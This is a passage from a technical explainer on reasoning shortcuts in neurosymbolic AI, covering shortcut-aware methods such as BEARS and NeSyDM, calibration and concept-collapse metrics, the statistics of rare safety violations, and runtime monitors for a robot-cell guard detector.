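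In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Håkan Karlsson Faronius and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires had disputed the importance of this assumption, showing that a more expressive model can learn worse concepts than an independent one. Their test task forbids two digits from both being 1, just as the robot cell's rule forbids "moving" and "open" from both being true. But their training data included the forbidden pair, and a labelled violation removes every shortcut under separate processing. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that a task without shortcuts can't show whether a model can represent uncertainty about them.

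They repeated the test and added XOR. The table reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. The joint model has one output for each pair of digits. The autoregressive model predicts the first digit, then uses that prediction to predict the second. The even-spread loss trains a model to divide its probability equally among all combinations that give the correct label.

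| Model and loss | Forbidden pair: digits correct | XOR: labels correct | XOR: calibration error on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual loss | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.55 |
| Independent, even-spread loss | 46.3% | 51.5% | 0.29 |
| Joint, usual loss | 69.3% | 99.7% | 0.45 |
| Joint, even-spread loss | 75.7% | 99.7% | 0.07 |
| Autoregressive, usual loss | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.55 |
| Autoregressive, even-spread loss | 88.8% | 99.9% | 0.10 |

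Giving up the independence assumption is therefore necessary for awareness on XOR but not sufficient. With the usual loss, the autoregressive model was as overconfident as the independent one. The even-spread loss removed most of this overconfidence, but it also made the model uncertain about digits that the forbidden-pair data had already determined. The loss treats each label separately, so it can spread probability over combinations that fit that label but that other examples have ruled out.

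### BEARS: an ensemble trained to disagree

The builder can avoid the problem without a new kind of extractor by averaging the outputs of a group of models, called an ensemble. Each model can treat the concepts as independent, as long as the builder combines the concepts within each model before averaging.

BEARS stands for "BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts". It trains the members one after another and rewards each new member for reading the training images differently from the earlier ones. For member number t, training maximises

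log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ KL(p_t(c | x) ‖ p̄(c | x)) + γ₂ H(p_t(c | x)),

averaged over the training set. The first term rewards the correct label. In the second, p̄ is the average prediction of all the members so far, including the new one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the first member reads an image as "still, closed" with certainty and the second reads it as "moving, closed", the divergence for the second member is ln 2, the highest value it can have with two members. H is the entropy of the new member's own prediction, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights.

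Marconato and colleagues proved that an ensemble of this kind can reach the highest possible concept uncertainty without losing label accuracy, though it may need as many members as there are remappings that fit. In practice they used five members, except on the driving dataset BDD-OIA, where they used 20. The table gives calibration errors for the concepts, averaged over five runs. The ordinary ensembles include a general-purpose diversity term that ignores the concepts.

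| Task and model | Single model | Ordinary ensemble | BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| MNIST-Half, Semantic Loss | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| MNIST-Half, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The MNIST-Half models read 43% of digits correctly with or without BEARS, so the method lowered their confidence without removing the shortcuts. (A fully confident model with 43% accuracy would have a calibration error of 0.57, so the published accuracies and errors were probably computed by counting digits differently.) Ordinary ensembles helped only a little, which suggests that their members mostly learned the same shortcut.

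On MNIST-Half, BEARS was confident about the 0 and uncertain about the digits from 1 to 4. The training sums also determine the 1, so the ensemble was more uncertain than necessary about that digit. On BDD-OIA, it was still badly overconfident on the full set of concepts, but the error for the concepts that govern moving forward and stopping fell from 0.75 to 0.14. The F1 score for the driving actions dropped from 0.72 to 0.70.

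The extra computation is mainly in training. On MNIST-Half, one batch took 0.073 seconds for the fifth BEARS member, compared with 0.011 seconds for a single DeepProbLog model, and the builder has to train all five members. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ also need tuning. If they are too small, the members converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the members stop solving the task. The entropy term made no noticeable difference on the digit tasks, but it was necessary on BDD-OIA because the divergence term alone didn't produce enough variety.

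### Getting the same uncertainty from one model

A single model can replace the ensemble if it represents dependence between concepts. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model, NeSyDM, which uses masked diffusion. It starts with every concept value hidden and fills the values in over several steps. Within each step it treats the concepts as independent, but each step depends on the values already filled in. In the robot cell, it could fill in "moving" for the arm in some samples and "still" in others, and choose "open" for the guard only when the arm is still. It would then be uncertain about both concepts without ever raising an alarm on a normal frame.

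The training loss has three parts. One trains the network to restore hidden concept values, another rewards values that lead to the correct label, and the third rewards variety among the values. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* states that, to scale, the method needs either rules that compile into a compact circuit or outputs that divide into smaller parts.

In June 2026, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, proposed a method that needs no special training at all. They start from the symmetries of the rules, meaning the exchanges of concept values that never change the label. If G is the set of these exchanges, the new prediction is

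p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹c | x), summed over every g in G.

In the main test, a network takes an image of one handwritten digit from 0 to 5. The training label gives only the digit's group: {0}, {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. If a trained network assigns an image probability 0.97 of being a 4, 0.02 of being a 3 and 0.01 of being a 5, averaging over the symmetries gives each of these digits a probability of one third. A confident reading of 0 does not change. The probability of each label also stays the same, because the method moves probability only between digits that share a label.

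They compared this with the other approaches, tuning both BEARS and NeSyDM for the task.

| Method | Models | Training passes | Labels correct | Calibration error on digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
| Averaging over symmetries | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Even-spread loss | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 0.054 |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| NeSyDM, longer training | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
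| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 0.102 |
| BEARS, stronger push to disagree | 5 | 20 | 67.8% | 0.185 |

NeSyDM was therefore better calibrated than BEARS in this test, even with less training. Only the symmetry method was given the exact symmetries, which was an advantage. When the researchers gave it a wrong set that also allowed exchanges between 0, 1 and 2, label accuracy fell to 83.5%, but the calibration error on the ambiguous digits stayed low, so they recommend checking label accuracy too. They have tested the symmetry method only on small digit tasks.

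The method also covers fewer shortcuts than its theory suggests. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf treat shortcuts as reversible exchanges of values, but many shortcuts in the robot cell, such as reading every guard as closed, are irreversible. If each concept may exchange only its own two values, the robot cell has no symmetries, so averaging over them changes nothing.

### What a low calibration error can hide

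A second test in the same paper shows that calibration error is an unreliable measure of awareness. The task is XOR, and the concepts are whether each of two digits is odd or even. Of 20 independently trained models, 55% had learned the inverted reading, which swaps odd and even. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf combined the models into ensembles without rewarding disagreement. One ensemble of ten had a calibration error of 0.589. The other ensemble of ten had an error of 0.005, because it happened to contain equal numbers of inverted and non-inverted models. An ensemble of all 20 had an error of 0.532.

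Despite that last figure, the ensemble's output was a useful warning. If 11 of 20 members are inverted, the average puts about 55% on the wrong value of every digit. Nearly every answer is then wrong with 55% confidence, which produces a large calibration error, but anyone who saw that probability would know not to rely on the answer.

A model can also have a low calibration error without learning the task. An independent model trained with the even-spread loss gave every concept a probability of one half and got only 50% of the labels right, no better than guessing. Its calibration error was 0.016, nearly as low as the 0.013 from averaging over symmetries. NeSyDM had an average error of 0.060, but two of its 20 runs never learned the task. A builder should therefore check label accuracy and the probabilities themselves before trusting a low calibration error.

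### Choosing which concepts to label

A shortcut-aware model can also reduce the number of concept labels needed to remove shortcuts, because its uncertainty shows which labels would be most informative. Choosing which training examples to label in this way is called active learning.

Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS on Kandinsky, the task with simple geometric figures. They first gave DeepProbLog concept labels for ten red squares, which was enough for it to solve the task with a shortcut. In each round they then revealed the shape and colour of the ten objects with the most uncertain concepts. With BEARS, the model identified more than 90% of the concepts correctly after 50 requests. Without it, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than choosing objects at random. The ordinary model assigned high confidence to its wrong concepts, so its uncertainty did not help identify which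 objects to label.

In the robot cell, the choice of which frame to label first affects how many labels are needed. Under the equal average of eight remappings, the frames with a still arm behind an open guard and a moving arm behind a closed one both have a concept entropy of 1.08 nats, while a still arm behind a closed guard has 1.04. The builder would therefore begin with one of the first two. Once that frame has a label, three remappings remain. The other frame in the pair then has an entropy of 1.10 nats, compared with 0.64 for the still arm behind a closed guard, so it comes next. The previous section found that labels for these two frames are sufficient. Someone who began with the least uncertain frame would need labels for all three.

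With joint processing, labels for all three normal combinations remove the model's uncertainty about every frame in the log. An aware model would then be uncertain only about the violation. The log doesn't contain the violation, so the builder can't request a label for it in advance, but the installed system could save frames about which the model is unusually uncertain for a person to inspect.

### Whether an unseen violation stands out

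The ideal average gives an unseen violation an alarm probability of 1/8, but none of the methods above trains a model to reproduce that average. They reward uncertainty on the training images, which are all normal in the robot cell.

An ensemble with separate processing could have three members, one that classifies every frame as "still, closed", another as "still, open" and the third as "moving, closed". All three fit the labels, and they disagree on every normal frame as much as three members can, with a concept entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The ensemble satisfies the BEARS objective as well as any ensemble of three could. But all three members are all-normal solutions, so the alarm probability for a violation is zero.

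The ensemble could instead consist of the intended remapping, the one that always reports a still arm and inverts the guard, and the one that inverts the arm and always reports a closed guard. It would have the same entropy as the previous ensemble on every normal frame, but would give a violation an alarm probability of 1/3. BEARS does not favor it over the previous ensemble. Any method that measures uncertainty only on normal frames has the same problem, because a model can be as uncertain as possible about all of them without using the image. Averaging over symmetries can't help either, because it never changes the probability of a label.

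A builder who plots the first ensemble's probability of an open guard would still see that the guard concept carries no information, because the value is 1/3 on every frame. If the log is known to contain both values of the arm and guard concepts, the builder could also reject any member whose output for either one never changes. Of the eight remappings, only the intended one passes this check.

Without such a check, detection depends on whether the ensemble includes the intended remapping. If training reached all eight remappings equally often, an ensemble of five independently trained members would include the intended one 49% of the time, and an ensemble of 20 would include it 93% of the time. Real training probably favours some remappings over others, and a driving task has far too many for 20 members to cover.

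The closest experimental evidence comes from MNIST-Half, where Marconato and colleagues also tested pairs of digits that were missing from the training data. Three ways of reading the digits fit the training sums. For the unseen pair of two 2s, they give sums of 4, 6 and 8, so an ideal ensemble would give each sum a probability of one third. The following figures for the models' confidence in the sums are rough estimates based on the published accuracies and calibration errors. DeepProbLog alone was about 98% confident on both familiar and unseen pairs, although it got only 6% of the unseen sums right. With BEARS, its confidence was about 90% on familiar pairs and 45% on unseen ones. The drop was similar for Logic Tensor Networks but smaller for the Semantic Loss, which remained about 76% confident on unseen pairs.

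An ensemble can therefore become less certain about combinations it has never seen. But the unseen pairs were common in the test set and had many possible sums, whereas violations are rare and every normal frame has the same label. None of the experiments on BEARS, the independence assumption or averaging over symmetries tested rare violations, so they don't show how many violations an aware model would flag or how many false alarms it would raise.

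## Testing whether a detector sees the violations

A detector's label accuracy on familiar data doesn't show whether it recognises violations. In the robot cell with separate processing, all eight remappings that fit the normal data would score 100% on normal test frames, even though seven of them miss every violation. Adding one violation per 10,000 test frames would barely lower the scores of those seven.

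Good concept scores on familiar data aren't enough either. In one experiment in *Moose* (2026), models had to identify pizza toppings after training on four pizzas whose recipes allowed anchovies and olives to occur together. Most methods identified nearly all the toppings on familiar pizzas. On five new recipes that broke this pairing, the paper's own methods reached only about 67% to 72% concept accuracy.

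The tests below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

### Comparing separately trained models

The easiest test needs no new labels. The tester trains several models from different random starting points until each predicts the labels well, then compares their concepts frame by frame. Marconato and colleagues explain in the overview that if a task has no shortcuts, all models that reach the optimum must agree on the concepts. Consistent disagreement between well-trained models therefore suggests shortcuts.

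Agreement among the models proves less, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. The eight remappings of the robot cell all read the normal frames differently, so if training produced each equally often, five models would agree about once in 4,000 attempts. But if 90% of training runs ended with a guard network that always outputs "closed", five models would agree on that error 59% of the time.

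Someone judging a finished product usually can't retrain it, but they can count how often it reports that the "if" part of each rule is true. If the power log shows the arm moving 40% of the time and the model reports movement in only 2% of frames, the model is missing most of the movement, and the rule counts as satisfied in the missed frames whatever else happens in them. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* gives satisfaction rates for the separate parts of a rule for a similar reason.

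### Scoring the concepts on a small labelled set

With a few hundred labelled frames, a tester can check the concepts directly. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for rare values. If the guard is open in one frame in 1,000, a network that always outputs "closed" is 99.9% accurate. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the model reports:

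F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The same network has an F1 score of almost 1 for "closed" and 0 for "open". Macro F1, the unweighted average of the two, is 0.50, low enough to reveal the failure on "open".

Averaging scores over many concepts can also hide a failure on one of them. For the driving tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues average the F1 scores of 21 concepts. A model that scored 0.95 on twenty of them and 0 on "pedestrian" would average 0.90, so a tester needs a separate score for each concept that an alarm depends on.

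A confusion matrix shows what the model mistakes for what. This one is for 200 normal frames and a model that reads every guard as closed:

| True combination | Read as still, closed | Read as still, open | Read as moving, closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, closed | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Still, open | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving, closed | 0 | 0 | 60 |

All 200 output labels are correct, but the second row shows that the model has never recognised an open guard.

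The tester should take the concepts straight from the extractor. Some systems can use the rules and the predicted label to correct the concepts afterwards, so a score for the corrected concepts partly measures the rules. Song and Hoehndorf therefore use the uncorrected outputs for their main comparisons.

### The concept-collapse score

Concept collapse summarises how many combinations the model never uses. The formula is

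Cls = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of different combinations that occur in the labelled test set or in the model's predictions, and p is the number that the model predicts at least once. In the table above, m is 3 and p is 2, so the collapse is 0.33. With separate processing, all seven shortcuts of the robot cell have a collapse of at least 0.33 on normal frames, so the score would reveal every one of them without a violation in the test set.

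Measuring collapse doesn't catch every reasoning shortcut, as Marconato and colleagues point out. A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still uses both values, so its collapse is zero. In the robot cell with joint processing, 24 of the 108 remappings that fit the data have zero collapse on normal frames, and 18 of those 24 miss the violation.

A single stray error can also hide a collapse, because the formula counts a combination as used once the model predicts it. If the model in the table misread one frame as "still, open", its score would fall from 0.33 to zero. The confusion matrix would still show the failure, so the score is better as a quick screen than as proof of good concepts.

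### Changing the rule

Another test, like the ambulance test in the second section, keeps the extractor but replaces the rule with one that depends on the concepts differently. In the robot cell, a tester could temporarily use the rule "raise an alarm whenever the guard is open" and check the alarms against the loading scans, then use "raise an alarm whenever the arm moves" and check those alarms against the power log. With separate processing, only the intended remapping passes both tests. Passing is much weaker evidence if the builder already trained on these records.

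A small drop under new rules doesn't prove that a model's concepts are good. In the ambulance test, a classifier built on the image-and-text model CLIP had the smallest drop of the five models, from 0.90 to 0.81, but also the lowest concept score, 0.43. Measurement error may explain part of that low concept score. Bortolotti and colleagues had to infer this model's concepts with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on its internal features, and they warn that such probes can underestimate what a network has learned.

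### Staging or simulating violations

A joint network that classifies all three normal combinations correctly can pass every test so far and still miss the violation. Finding out whether it does requires testing it on a moving arm behind an open guard.

In the robot cell, engineers could stage a violation in set-up mode, at low speed and with nobody inside. They should vary the lighting, the arm's position and how far the guard is open, and keep these frames out of the training data. Staging violations is harder on a public road, so testers usually simulate them instead. The generator for SDD-OIA, the set of artificial street scenes used in the ambulance test, picks a label, then picks concepts that produce it, and then renders the image. A tester can therefore generate as many examples of a rare situation as needed.

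Software can also help decide what to simulate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems for self-driving cars. TARGET translates written traffic rules into a structured description and then into test scenarios, and SAFE reconstructs crashes from accident reports and road sketches. Zheng and colleagues want tests to cover rule violations, known failures, hazardous combinations of conditions and situations close to a safety limit. The last group would include situations where the guard is open by only a hand's width.

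Simulated images are good for finding a detector's weaknesses. But they never look exactly like images from the real camera, so an estimate of the miss rate should come from real frames.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a detector catches 99% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal frames. If one frame in 10,000 is a violation, a million frames contain 100 violations and 999,900 normal frames. The detector catches 99 of the violations and raises 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is 99 / 10,098, or about 1%. A camera that takes one frame per second would produce about 864 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 normal frames.

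Some scores therefore depend heavily on the share of violations in the test set. This detector has an F1 score of 0.99 on a test set with equal numbers of violations and normal frames, but only 0.02 in the factory. Galván-López and colleagues left out the F1 score for sums in one of their digit tasks because some sums are much more common than others. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the share of violations, so a test report should give both.

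Many test sets contain too few violations to show that a detector rarely misses them. If a detector misses 5% of violations, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. A tester who sees no misses in 59 violations can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. If the detector misses one, the tester needs 93 violations to make the same claim. To claim a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence, the tester needs 299 violations with no misses.

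The 59 test violations have to be separate events. Fifty-nine frames from one incident share the same lighting, arm position and guard, so they provide little more evidence than one frame. The calculation also assumes that the test violations resemble those the detector will meet later, and staged violations include only the kinds somebody thought of. If several rules share an alarm, each rule needs its own 59 test violations.

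Normal frames are easier to collect than frames with violations. If the detector raises no false alarms on about 30,000 independent normal frames, that supports the claim that its false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000.

AUROC, the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random normal frame, can mislead. The detector with 1% precision has an AUROC of 0.99 if it outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm". AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A detector that scores every violation just below the top 5% of normal frames has an AUROC of 0.95, but it catches nothing at any threshold that keeps false alarms below 5%. Another detector might score half the violations above every normal frame and be unable to tell the other half from normal frames. Its AUROC is only 0.75, although it can catch half the violations with no false alarms.

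The AUROC also depends on which normal frames are in the test. The fifth section described a detector that flags every moving arm and gets an AUROC of 0.8, because the arm is stationary in most normal frames. If the test included only normal frames in which the arm moves, the detector would score 0.5. Recall at the highest false-alarm rate the factory can tolerate is a safer measure.

### The rsbench tasks and progress since 2024

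Many of the tests in this field come from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. It includes existing and new tasks, measures of label and concept quality, and countrss, a tool that counts reasoning shortcuts. The arithmetic tasks are MNMath, in which the model solves small systems of equations in handwritten digits, and two restricted versions of digit addition. The logic tasks are Kand-Logic, CLE4EVR and MNLogic. In MNLogic, the rule can be a random formula over handwritten zeros and ones. The driving tasks are BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA.

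The table gives F1 scores for labels and concepts, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | EvenOdd: labels | EvenOdd: concepts | Kand-Logic: labels | Kand-Logic: concepts | SDD-OIA: labels | SDD-OIA: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
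| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| CLIP-based classifier | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

No model learned good concepts on any of the three tasks. The concept bottleneck model did best, but it was the only one given concept labels, from 20 labelled examples on Kand-Logic to about 700 on SDD-OIA. Where label scores are low, as for Logic Tensor Networks on EvenOdd, part of the concept error must come from ordinary learning failures. A low collapse score does not guarantee good concepts, since Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse score of 0.00 on Kand-Logic but a concept score of only 0.35.

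Prototype methods have since nearly solved the simpler tasks, provided they get a few concept labels. Without such labels, the older remedies that Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested on EvenOdd did much worse. With reconstruction alone, all three neurosymbolic models scored 0.07 or below. Adding entropy maximisation raised Logic Tensor Networks to 0.61, but DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss stayed below 0.10.

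Driving scenes remain difficult, even with prototypes. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested vision-language models on 1,000 SDD-OIA images with combinations of actions held out from training. Fine-tuning improved concept recognition even on these images, but models trained end to end struggled to learn the traffic rules from data. This favours combining a fine-tuned concept extractor with fixed rules, at least where concept labels are available.

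None of these scores measures how well a model detects rare violations. Researchers could measure this with the SDD-OIA generator, because it lets them control which concepts and labels appear in training. They could train copies of the same model on datasets with violations in one image out of 10, 1,000 or 10,000, then measure each copy's recall on a fixed set of violations.

### NEUPRO and the REASON robot images

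In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much better results on real robots. Their system, NEUPRO, learns predicates, concepts that can describe a relation, such as "the robot is holding the scissors". They tested it on REASON, their own collection of robot images with seven safety tasks, such as keeping sharp objects away from people.

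NEUPRO works in four steps:

1. Grounding DINO, a pre-trained network that finds objects from a text description, locates the objects named in the rules.
2. A small network takes the features of these objects and outputs a probability for each predicate.
3. The inference layer multiplies the probabilities of a rule's conditions. If several objects could break the rule, it takes a smooth version of the maximum over them.
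4. Training compares the result for each applicable rule with a label that says whether the scene satisfies that rule.

The training loss therefore needs no labels for the predicates. NEUPRO classified between 92% and 100% of scenes correctly on the individual tasks, and 92% when one model handled all seven. Ordinary classifiers, trained separately for each task, scored between 79% and 98%. NEUPRO recognised eight predicates more accurately than two vision-language models did. Those models were small, with 9 and 4 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

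At first sight, this contradicts the finding that output labels leave concepts ambiguous. The set-up explains most of the difference.

Each label refers to a particular rule, so the system can't confuse two violations that share an alarm. The rules also reuse predicates such as "close to", and each reuse adds a constraint, as training on a second task does. Grounding DINO has already learned from other data what scissors and people look like, so NEUPRO only has to learn how the objects relate, from features selected for the objects in the rule. This comes close to separate processing with the object names already fixed.

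Ruling out shortcuts also depends on which combinations of concepts the training data cover. For example, a network might read "holding" and "close" separately to check the rule that the robot must not hold scissors close to a person. If the training data contain every combination of the two, including labelled violations, only the correct reading fits the data. If no scene shows the robot holding scissors far from anyone, the network could treat "close" as always true, and the model would raise false alarms. If no scene breaks the rule, the problem is the same as in the robot cell.

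Judging by the scores, violations were probably common in REASON. On the task about objects near an edge or another object, the ordinary classifier was right 79% of the time. If fewer than 21% of those test scenes had been violations, answering "safe" every time would have scored higher. The test conditions were probably very different from a factory log with one violation in 10,000 frames.

The test of the predicates also used only five images for each. Even a perfect result on five independent images is compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. REASON is good evidence that a model can learn useful predicates from labels for individual rules when violations are well represented and a pre-trained detector finds the objects, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a log with almost no violations.

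REASON has a comparison worth copying, in which Ye and colleagues tested the same spatial relation with different objects. For example, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but holding a towel there is safe. The vision-language model Qwen3.5 was right on 96% of the soft objects and none of the hard ones, so it was calling nearly everything safe. Its 48% average alone would not have shown this. NEUPRO, which had background knowledge about which objects are hard, got all of them right.

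Ye and colleagues acknowledge that NEUPRO has no information about objects that Grounding DINO misses. It also processes single images, so it can't detect that an object is about to fall. In a robot cell, a builder should have the system give a warning instead of a "normal" label when it doesn't detect a guard.

### What a runtime monitor needs

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates. In an October 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues set out what such monitors should do in physical systems with learned components. They propose an architecture and report no new experiments.

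Each monitor should check conditions that trace back to a written requirement. Its designer should state which variables the monitor can observe, how much history it keeps, how it represents uncertainty and under what conditions it can reliably detect a violation. This step rules out some requirements because they depend on future events or on states that no sensor measures.

An extractor that reports "guard closed" should also pass on the evidence for that reading, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid, as Zheng and colleagues ask. If these conditions fail, it should output "unknown". Testing then helps set the threshold for intervention, though they stress that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee.

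A monitor must also be able to trigger a response. The agenda builds on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when the monitor flags the advanced one as untrustworthy. In the robot cell, the simple controller could just stop the arm.

None of this helps if the monitor relies on wrong concepts. Zheng and colleagues warn that reasoning can be correct about a symbolic model of the world that is wrong, for example because it omits a pedestrian. If an extractor always outputs "closed", a monitor that checks M → G on those outputs will never intervene. The builder can avoid this by giving the monitor an independent source, such as a position switch on the guard, and stopping the arm whenever the switch and the camera disagree.

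### A checklist for judging someone else's detector

1. **Violations in the data.** How many separate violations of each rule did the training and test sets contain, and were they real, staged or simulated?
2. **Misses.** How many held-out violations of each rule did the detector catch? Without at least 59 separate events, nobody can claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence.
3. **False alarms.** How many does it raise per day on ordinary footage, at the threshold that will be in use?
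4. **Concepts.** What does the confusion matrix show for each concept that an alarm depends on, using the extractor's own outputs?
5. **Empty rules.** Does the model report the "if" part of each rule about as often as it really occurs?
6. **Extractor design.** Does one network read the whole image? If so, tests on normal frames can't rule out a missed violation, however many there are.
7. **Repeat runs.** Do models trained from different starting points agree on the concepts?
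8. **Future rules.** Which rules might change, and has anyone tested the same concepts under the new ones?
9. **Failures in use.** What happens when the camera can't see the guard, and does any other sensor check the result?
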